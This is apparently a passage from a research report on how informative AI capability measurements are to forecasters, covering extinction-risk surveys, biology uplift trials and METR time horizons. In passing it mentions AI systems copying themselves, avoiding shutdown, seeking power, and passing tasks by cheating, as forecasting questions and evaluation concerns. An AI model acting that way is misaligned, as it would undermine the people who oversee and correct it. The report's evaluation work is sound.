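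Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. They later spent about 20 minutes per question on 13 of them and on ten popular questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets, although one person skipped some. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative about extinction as the popular ones (*p* = .025). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (*p* = .10).

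Eleven experts concerned about AI risk also rated some of the questions. The table shows the average scores for the superforecasters' top five questions and for some others relevant to choosing an AI measurement.

| Event | Date | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response doesn't reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
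| AI shuts many people out of voting, their money, housing or the like | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system that has sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and fairly cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
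| AI passes a demanding Turing test | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI matches graduate students in an exam on their own subjects | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| A language model beats a top chess grandmaster | 2028 | 0.00% | Not asked |

An aligned system is, roughly, one that reliably does what its developers intend.

The superforecasters' best question would resolve only about 6% of their uncertainty, and it is about a catastrophe that no funder would wait for. The three questions most like benchmarks gave them almost no information about extinction. The concerned experts would learn much more from the exam, but for them, too, most of the information would come late, with scores averaging 0.63% for questions resolving by 2030 and 5.9% for later ones. A funder focused mainly on extinction should therefore doubt that a capability benchmark with results in two years will change many minds about it.

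The way the questions were selected makes the ninefold advantage less impressive. Users of forecasting sites pick questions that interest them, and nobody had selected the popular questions for what they imply about extinction. Most of the 13 interview questions had passed a first round that favoured high scores, so the average for all 75 might be lower. The result still suggests that asking experts what would change their minds is better than using popular questions.

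The results don't support a ranking of individual questions. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the differences between two questions' average scores was statistically significant, and single respondents produced some of the highest averages. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that AI would shut many people out of public life by 2030, but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if that happened. This person's score for the question was 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. More than nine-tenths of the 25% came from the outcome that the person considered 0.5% likely.

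McCaslin and colleagues defend using averages because an outlier in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. That may be true, but a group of eight is too small to show whether an outlier represents a faction or just made a mistake. The superforecasters' average probability of extinction was just as unstable, rising from 0.25% in the main survey to 0.94% in a later one, although only two of the seven people who answered again had changed their forecasts.

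The quick first round, held two months before the longer one, gives a rough check on whether people repeat their answers. For questions resolving by 2030, the correlation between a person's scores in the two rounds was 0.03, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Every respondent's score for the question on deep-learning revenue was zero in the first round, but the question ranked second among the 2030 questions in the longer round. We would expect some change, because a minute is very little time and the wording of at least one question had changed. For questions with later dates, the correlation was 0.99, but this probably reflects one question that scored very high in both rounds because of a single extreme answer. Most of the other questions in this group had correlations between 0.1 and 0.4.

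### Questions that would bring two sides together

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's forecast of a larger question. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project from April and May 2023 in which the institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Eleven were concerned experts and eleven were sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and held video calls. The median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the project, and the median sceptic spent 80.

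The two groups barely converged. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) fell from 25% to 20%, and several people attributed their change to news outside the project. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap.

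One of the strongest near-term cruxes was whether an evaluation by METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous autonomous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely and the median sceptic 1%. The sceptics had little patience with theoretical arguments for AI risk, but such a finding would raise their median probability of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. Years without one would somewhat reassure the concerned group. The question's median score was 0.90% among sceptics, the second highest on their list, and 1.35% among the concerned.

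Many other often-debated questions had no value to the median person in either group. These included whether American economic growth would average more than 4% a year up to 2030, and whether AI would write published review articles and top-ten phone apps by itself. A question on AI solving novel mathematics problems scored zero for the median sceptic and 0.29% for the median concerned participant.

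Both groups would also learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. The sceptics' top question was whether superforecasters as a group would revise their views on AI risk, and one of the concerned group's top questions was whether respected alignment researchers would. The researchers think this more likely reflects trust in other people's information than conformity. If so, a measurement could influence many people who never read it, through a few people they trust. A funder could therefore learn more by interviewing those few than by surveying a larger number of their followers.

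A question can be informative to each side without bringing the two sides closer, so Rosenberg and colleagues also calculate a "value of discrimination". They define the disagreement between two people with probabilities *a* and *b* by how much each would gain in forecasting accuracy by adopting the other's view, if the other were right:

*D* = KL(*a*, *b*) + KL(*b*, *a*)

The researchers calculate *D* for today's forecasts, for the forecasts if the result occurs and for the forecasts if it doesn't. The value of discrimination is today's *D* minus the expected *D* once the outcome is known. The two people may disagree about how likely the result is, so the researchers use the geometric mean of their odds.

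The forecaster from the earlier example starts at 10% and would move to 30% after a pass or 5% after a failure. A sceptic might start at 1%, think a pass only 2% likely, and move to 25% if it happened. The compromise probability of a pass is then 6.7%, and the test would remove about 54% of their disagreement on average. If the sceptic instead agreed that a pass was 20% likely but would stay at 1% whatever happened, the test would still score 13.6% for the first forecaster, but it would increase the expected disagreement by about a quarter.

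On this measure, METR's finding was the best crux. It would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The effect is so small partly because sceptics can't expect to move far. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, give more than a one-in-ten chance of ever rising above 1%. Another reason is that the forecasts run to 2100, and much of the evidence that could settle the matter will appear after 2030. The participants may also have missed the best question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* suggests that milestones on better future benchmarks might be stronger cruxes than those the participants found.

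### METR's pilot on automated AI research

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, published in August 2025, reports a pilot survey about an outcome much closer to METR's own tests. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold, and how hypothetical test results would change their answers.

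The participants needed a definition of progress that covered both more computing power and better algorithms, so METR used "effective compute". It measures how many times the older model's computing power a developer would have needed to match a newer model using the older model's algorithms. If the newer model used twice the computing power and its algorithms were twice as efficient, effective compute grew fourfold. Because no single benchmark can compare models of very different ability, the definition relies on an imagined panel of experts who judge the models' relative economic value. A threefold acceleration meant that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

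With no test result assumed, the experts' median probability of this was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought a sharp acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely. They thought improvements made after a model's initial training were the part most likely to speed up.

The participants then assumed that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concluded that observing success or failure on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration.

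The numbers don't fully support that conclusion, because they cover only forecasts after success. Imagine an expert and a superforecaster whose forecasts match their groups' medians and who both think success is 20% likely. If the systems failed, the superforecaster's forecast would have to fall to 5.5% to be consistent, while the expert's would stay at almost 20%. The gap would widen to about 14 points, and expected disagreement would rise on the measure used in the adversarial collaboration. Real group medians don't have to follow this arithmetic, and some individual experts may have moved a lot in either direction. But a funder should ask for forecasts conditional on each result before paying for a test to settle a dispute.

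The test would score about 5% of the maximum for the imagined superforecaster, which is high compared with the extinction studies, and almost nothing for the imagined expert. The deadline may explain the experts' small change. A two-year period that ends before 2029 must begin by the start of 2027, so success on month-long projects might come too late to matter for this question.

The pilot also covered RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day. Both groups agreed that they would learn little from scores above human performance, since many participants already expected AI systems to reach that level by 2027. One participant called superhuman coding "essentially the baseline scenario". The formula shows why such an expected result can't change a forecast much, and why only a surprising failure to reach human performance could be very informative. For example, if a forecaster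 who gives an outcome a 10% chance thinks a test result is 90% likely, seeing that result can raise the 10% to no more than about 11%.

RE-Bench had other problems besides its results being expected. One participant thought it left out novelty and open-ended planning, which might matter a lot for speeding up research. Another expected developers to train to the test, even if unintentionally, so that high scores wouldn't translate into similar performance on other work. Other evidence also suggests that RE-Bench scores were easy to foresee. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for RE-Bench in 2025 was about right, while the median for the hacking benchmark Cybench was 20 percentage points too low.

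The comparison favours longer and less structured tasks, although METR notes that the two kinds of task may differ in other ways that mattered to the participants. The difference has become more important since 2025. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% time horizon on easy-to-verify software tasks at around 20 times the figure on METR's set. Success on software tasks that a computer can easily check is a poor proxy for success on the pilot's open-ended research projects.

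Participants also considered a consensus among a panel of experts that AI could replace human researchers, a result no benchmark could deliver. The experts among the participants thought this would make threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

A second set of questions covered whether acceleration would lead to extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or a doubling or halving of world energy consumption within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for each of the four events, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' forecasts by similar proportions, so a large gap remained. The experts generally took threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, which they expected to change energy use drastically. Superforecasters disagreed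 about what it implied, and thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent the worst outcomes. A test that settled whether AI research would speed up would therefore leave most of the disagreement about its consequences unresolved.

The medians are only suggestive, because there were just 18 participants and some seemed to interpret the definitions differently. METR warns that some medians are fragile because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes related questions that the Forecasting Research Institute has since put to its regular panel of experts and superforecasters.

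### Informative results that change no decision

The scores don't measure whether anyone would act differently. The noisy safeguard test scores about 4.6% of the maximum, higher than all but one of the questions the superforecasters rated. Yet it has no value for the company's decision, because it could move the company's estimate from 5% to either 7.8% or 2%, and neither result would take it past the 10% threshold.

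A test with a low score can still be valuable. Suppose the company starts at exactly 10%, and a different test is equally likely to move it to 12% or to 8%. This test scores only 0.7%. But half the time, the company can skip the $10 million safeguard and accept an expected loss of $8 million, which saves $2 million. The test is therefore worth $1 million per model, but a funder who ranked the two tests by score would choose the first one, which is worth nothing.

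The choice of outcome creates a similar problem. Few companies or regulators have a rule that depends on a forecast of extinction by 2100, even though the question may interest everyone. The result of a hacking test might barely change anyone's forecast of extinction but still determine whether a company can release a model next month. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration said that a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. For someone with that view, even a result that closed the whole gap between the two groups would have little decision value.

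A funder can adapt the method to deal with this by asking about decisions as well as distant outcomes. The funder would ask a named official or company manager how likely they think each result is and what they would do after it. The answers would show whether the test could change the decision, but they would still depend on people's ability to predict their own reactions.

### Do people know how they will react?

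Nobody yet knows how accurate these predictions are. Most of the questions in the extinction studies will resolve in 2030 or later, and nobody can check the forecasts for 2100 in time to use them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the same participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they have updated as they said they would.

Early signs suggest that a small change in a question can determine whether a positive answer raises or lowers a forecast. In the conditional-trees study, the experts' probability of extinction would rise by a factor of 1.9 on average if AI systems shut many people out of public life. Many of the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration were also experts in that study, and Rosenberg and colleagues gave the concerned group two versions of a question about escalating disasters caused by AI. In both versions, the group's median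 probability of catastrophe would be about 23% if the disasters did not happen. If they did happen, it would be 37% in one version and 17% in the other.

A disaster could reasonably raise or lower a forecaster's estimate of AI risk, because it would be evidence that AI is dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting. When a reader raised this point about the conditional-trees study, the Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that those experts might not expect society to respond well to that particular kind of harm.

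Most participants in the adversarial collaboration seem to have asked what kind of world they would be living in if the event happened, rather than what the event would cause. A forecaster who believes strict AI rules would help might still become more worried on hearing that a government had passed them, because something alarming had probably prompted the rules. Similarly, a forecast conditional on a high score on a dangerous-capability test reflects what the score would reveal about AI rather than the effects of publishing it, so it can't capture a steering effect.

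People may also misjudge how likely a result is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. If forecasters keep underestimating it, they will consider high scores unlikely when they are nearly certain, and a funder who relies on their forecasts will overrate tests that AI systems are about to pass.

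A fairer test of the method would use a result that arrives within months. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* explains that the institute had the chance to run such a test when it collected forecasts about a laboratory biology trial, because participants could state in advance how each possible result would change their estimates of biological risk and then give new estimates after seeing the actual result.

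## Comparing forecasts before and after a biology result

The laboratory trial was the second biology measurement on which the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts. The first was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark of expert-written questions about what to do when a virology experiment goes wrong.

### A threshold that models had already crossed

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how 13 hypothetical advances in AI would change that chance. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if a model matched a top-performing team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities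 Test (VCT).

A single forecaster can hold both views only if they think the VCT result is unlikely. They could give the result a probability of at most 0.3/1.5, or 20%, even if they saw no risk without it. If they still saw a risk of 0.15% without it, perhaps from laboratory accidents, they could give it a probability of only about 11%.

Group medians can violate this limit because the median forecaster may differ from question to question. Suppose three forecasters put the risk at 0.1%, 0.3% and 2%, respectively. Assuming the VCT result, they would put it at 1.5%, 0.5% and 3%, and they give that result probabilities of 5%, 50% and 60%. Each forecaster's answers are consistent, but the medians are 0.3%, 1.5% and 50%, and no one could consistently hold all three. A funder should therefore score a proposed test separately for each respondent, then take the median of the scores.

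Most respondents didn't expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. When the institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. For a forecaster with the median views who gave this result a 10% chance, it would have scored about 7.5% on the institute's measure of informativeness, which is high for a question about a rare catastrophe. But the information came from running a current model on an existing benchmark, so no new benchmark was needed.

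The survey also asked about precautions, which makes it more useful for decisions. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. This fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) and the law required makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. In that scenario, the precautions would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year.

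### A trial with 153 novices

A high VCT score doesn't show that a model can help an untrained person in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site, that tested whether models can give such help. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that represented steps in making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the work didn't know which group it came from.

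The preregistered main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but with so few successes its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Other results suggest a small benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also analyzed all the tasks together and estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered.

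Most people had expected much higher success rates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the main outcome before they knew the result. The table compares some of their median forecasts with the rates the researchers assumed when planning the trial.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
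| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The groups were small, so the differences between them are uncertain, but a funder who had asked only virologists would have received the least accurate forecasts.

The planning assumption determined the size of the trial. At the assumed success rates, about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting the effect. At the success rate the internet-only group actually achieved, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If the trial had been planned using the superforecasters' medians, it would have needed about 280 people per group. However, Active Site didn't approach the institute until August 2025, the trial's last month. METR (2026),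 one of whose researchers helped run the trial, estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT. Before paying for a trial of that size, a funder could ask forecasters what success rates to expect and whether the planned sample is large enough.

### A small change in the larger forecast

The institute had also asked about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

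If the changes had been random, a split as uneven as 26 to nine would occur only about six times in a thousand, so the downward shift was probably real. Its size is less certain because the institute's post gives the first median for all 77 forecasters as 0.3% in one place and 0.2% in another, a discrepancy as large as the change itself. The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions by the second survey, and no comparison group saw those predictions without the trial's results. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

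The surprising result changed the larger forecast only a little, partly because the trial was much better evidence about how hard the tasks were than about how much AI helped. If the AI group's true success rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. But the median forecasts of 12% and 27% imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the trial's confidence interval, so someone who expected AI to double novices' success had little reason to abandon that view.

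Much of the outbreak risk may also come from sources other than novices, since the question included accidental laboratory leaks and attacks by trained scientists. If AI-assisted novices accounted for a third of a 0.3% risk, even proof that AI gave them no help could lower the total only to 0.2%. Consistent with this, the forecasters cut their estimates of novices' ability to complete the full virus-making process by notably more than their estimates of outbreak risk.

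The dates differed too. The trial tested models from mid-2025, while the outbreak question was about 2028, and forecasters expected AI models to be more helpful by then.

### What closer agreement is worth

The institute also reports notably narrower ranges of forecasts in the second survey. In the first, the middle half of the outbreak forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Closer agreement among forecasters can have decision value even when the median barely moves. Suppose an official would support an expensive precaution only if the risk were above 0.5%. In the first survey, at least a quarter of the forecasters put the risk above 0.5% and more than half put it below, so the official could have found expert support for either choice. If nearly everyone put it below 0.5% after a trial, the official could stop waiting for the experts to agree and spend the money on something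 else.

Narrower disagreement between forecasters helps only if the new consensus is more accurate than the old range of views. People who see one another's forecasts may move towards the middle without learning anything about the risk, and the institute can't separate that effect from the effect of the trial. The agreement could also be temporary, because companies were already replacing the models in the trial. A funder shouldn't count all of the narrowing as a benefit of the measurement.

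### The value of repeating the trial

The forecasters also estimated the outbreak risk for several possible results if the study were repeated in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.3% if about 5% of the AI group succeeded at the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. The 25% scenario assumed that 5% of the internet-only group succeeded, so AI would have raised the success rate fivefold.

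These answers allow a rough check on whether people change their minds as much as they predict. In the hypothetical answers, a fall in the AI group's success rate from 25% to 5% cut the median risk estimate by more than half. When forecasters who had expected 27% learned that the rate was 5%, their median estimate fell by only a third. The comparison is loose because the hypothetical results were for later models. The institute's post also compares medians, but a proper check would compare each person's predicted change with their actual change.

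To value the repeat, assume a 10% chance that 25% of the AI group succeeds. A forecaster who starts at 0.3% and would move to 0.7% after that result must move to about 0.26% otherwise. The institute's informativeness formula then gives

[ 0.1 × 0.00194 + 0.9 × 0.000035 ] / 0.0204 ≈ 1.1%

We would therefore expect the repeat to remove only about 1.1% of this person's uncertainty about an outbreak. Even a 10% chance may be too high, since the median forecast for the AI group was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. If the chance were 2%, that figure would fall to about 0.2%.

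The repeat could still be worth much more than it costs. Suppose a government could remove the entire risk of a $1 trillion outbreak for $5 billion a year. The expected damage is $3 billion at a risk of 0.3%, so the government should not buy the precaution, but at 0.7% it is $7 billion and the government should. A repeat with a 10% chance of the 25% result would then be worth $200 million for one year's decision, about a hundred times what the first trial cost. But if the precaution cost only $2 billion a year, the government should buy it at either risk, and the repeat would have no value for this decision.

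The model in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* implies that a given amount of uplift would matter much more than the forecasters thought. It combines historical cases with expert judgement to estimate risk from capability results. Suppose AI raised the share of people with science or engineering degrees who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan attacks. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The estimated extra harm is 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion.

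In the forecasters' answers, a gain of 20 percentage points in the trial raised the risk only from 0.3% to 0.7%. The difference is probably mainly because the model starts with people who can already make a virus and plan an attack, while people in the trial attempted separate, simplified tasks in an equipped laboratory with the materials provided. We can only guess how much success in such a trial raises the number of people who could cause an epidemic, and the value of a repeat depends heavily on the answer.

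### Why the benchmark and the trial pointed in different directions

The two measurements moved forecasts in opposite directions, even though both involved o3. Experts had said a model matching top virologists on the VCT would make a major epidemic five times as likely. After the trial, forecasters thought an outbreak was somewhat less likely than before.

The VCT result seems to have had less effect than the experts had predicted, even before the trial's results came out. By the time the institute surveyed the 77 forecasters, o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. Yet the forecasters' median for the outbreak risk was around 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts' figure before they assumed any VCT result. The two groups were different people, and some of the 77 may not have known about o3's score. A model beating experts may also have sounded more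 alarming as a distant hypothetical than after it had happened without a disaster following.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the benchmark overstates how much a model can help a novice. Experts wrote the VCT's questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognize a wrong answer. Other findings from the trial support this explanation. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Heavier users of the models did no better on the one task with enough successes to test this.

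The models also made mistakes. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how SecureBio and the research organization RAND reanalyzed the participants' notebooks and conversations. They looked at one core task that began with planning on a computer, where an AI model should have been most useful. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting an important part of the plan right, but according to the notebooks, only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task, or 41% of those with a workable plan, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

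This weakens the idea that a lack of practical skill held the novices back, although people who got the plan right may also have been better at the laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with poorly written requests. They therefore think a new trial could find more uplift.

The gain could still be limited. If all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had followed a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, the group's success rate on that task would have doubled from 16% to about 32%. But Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a success rate of only 18% for the same group on another core task. Better planning on the first task therefore couldn't have raised completion of all three core tasks above 18%, and reaching 25% would require improvement on at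 least two tasks.

### Uplift studies published in 2026

A second uplift study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), appeared in the same month as the trial and found a large effect. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, including the VCT. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts without it.

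The models were of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so newer AI can't explain the larger effect. The most likely explanation is the kind of task, since the models are best at answering questions on a screen and the novices didn't have to carry out the advice by hand. The study had only 57 participants, and ten of them did all of the written and multiple-choice work, alternating between working with and without AI help. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that people could gain more by learning to use the same models better.

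*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, also concludes that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for laboratory work. It adds that the effect may depend on the user's expertise, and that specialists in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The Active Site trial tested only novices. METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. A funder mainly worried about trained scientists would learn little from another novice trial.

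The VCT has become less useful for ruling out danger. SecureBio reports that a pre-release model outscored every expert on it, so the next model's score will provide little evidence about whether AI has reached expert level. A laboratory trial can still measure large improvements, but it is slow. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that such experiments can take months to plan and run. Companies launched four new leading models during the Active Site trial.

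Active Site intends to repeat its trial as models improve. METR proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check what benchmark scores mean, while companies continue to run the benchmarks on every model. Once a trial has recruited its participants, adding another model costs little. The proposal relies on companies being able to strengthen their safeguards after release if a trial finds a problem. A company can't do this for a model whose weights anyone can download, because it can't take back the copies.

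## Which measurements changed published AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone, such as doing all of a company's software engineering. Several forecasters have published timelines, revised them more than once and explained why, so there is a record, covering several years, of how they reacted to real measurements. The measurement they discuss most is METR's time horizon. Even Transformer's critical article *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called this measurement "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

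### From task times to dates

METR has about four skilled professionals try a typical task and takes the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as the task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no usable human time for 29% of its tasks and uses an expert's estimate for those. METR fits each AI model's success curve by choosing the 50% time horizon *h* and the steepness *b* that make the observed successes and failures most probable. In this fit, each task in a large family of similar tasks gets less weight.

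The curve also gives the task length for any other success rate *p*:

*t*(*p*) = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*b*)

For a success rate of 80%, the bracket equals one quarter. If *b* is 1, the 80% time horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50% time horizon, and a flatter curve widens the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% time horizon of just over one hour. Forecasters interested in when companies could rely on AI often use the 80% figure.

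To turn a time horizon into a date, a forecaster also needs to know how fast it is growing and how long it must become:

time left = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

Extrapolating the seven-month doubling time in METR's March 2025 paper gave a 50% time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, later wrote in a note for METR that the doubling time and this date matter more than any single model's score. For example, METR currently estimates a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, about five doublings short of 167 hours. If the true figure were half that, the date would slip by one doubling time, and if the doubling time were one month longer, it would slip by five months.

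### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026 METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. According to *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The removals and updates mostly dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors and tasks that a model could pass by cheating.

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106), 50% time horizon | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
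| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The models were the same as before, but the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore reflect a slightly different trend.

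Five doublings from the end of 2025 would end in August 2028 at the long-run rate, September 2027 at the new rate since 2023, and early 2027 at the new rate since 2024. The choice of starting year shifts the date by about a year and a half, and the change of tasks shifts it by about six months for the trend since 2023.

*METR Time Horizons*, one reader's response, inferred from the revision that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, and said this suggested a median of three years to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly everything people can. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

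### How precise are the readings?

The larger set has 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. Leading models now pass most of the shorter tasks, so the estimates for those models depend heavily on the few long ones.

They also depend on how METR analyses the results. In a research note from March 2026, METR tried several reasonable alternatives on Claude Opus 4.6:

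- If the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve flatter, which pushes its midpoint towards longer tasks, so a strictly better performance can produce a lower score.
- Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. This came almost entirely from a handful of AI research tasks, and Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them.
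- Correcting for errors in the task lengths might reduce it by about 30%, although the note can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Four-fifths of individual human times are within a factor of three of the true length, and the longest tasks in a noisy set are likely to be overestimates.

METR had also just corrected a mistake that had inflated recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The note concludes that all of this usually matters less than which tasks are in the set.

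The growth rate of METR's time horizons is much more reliable than the individual readings. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in human completion times could raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same amount moves the whole trend line without changing its slope. The analyst couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for harder tasks, which would affect the slope.

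Nguyen and Fithian raise a problem that more precise timing wouldn't fix. They used a more flexible model of how difficulty for AI depends on task length and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models' time horizons passed through most of the 2-to-30-minute range after GPT-4, so the fast growth measured since 2023 may overstate how quickly the models became capable of harder work. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons grew exponentially.

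By May 2026 METR's tasks were too easy. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added the warning about readings above 16 hours. It then stopped updating the chart until it released longer tasks in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report by The Information, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

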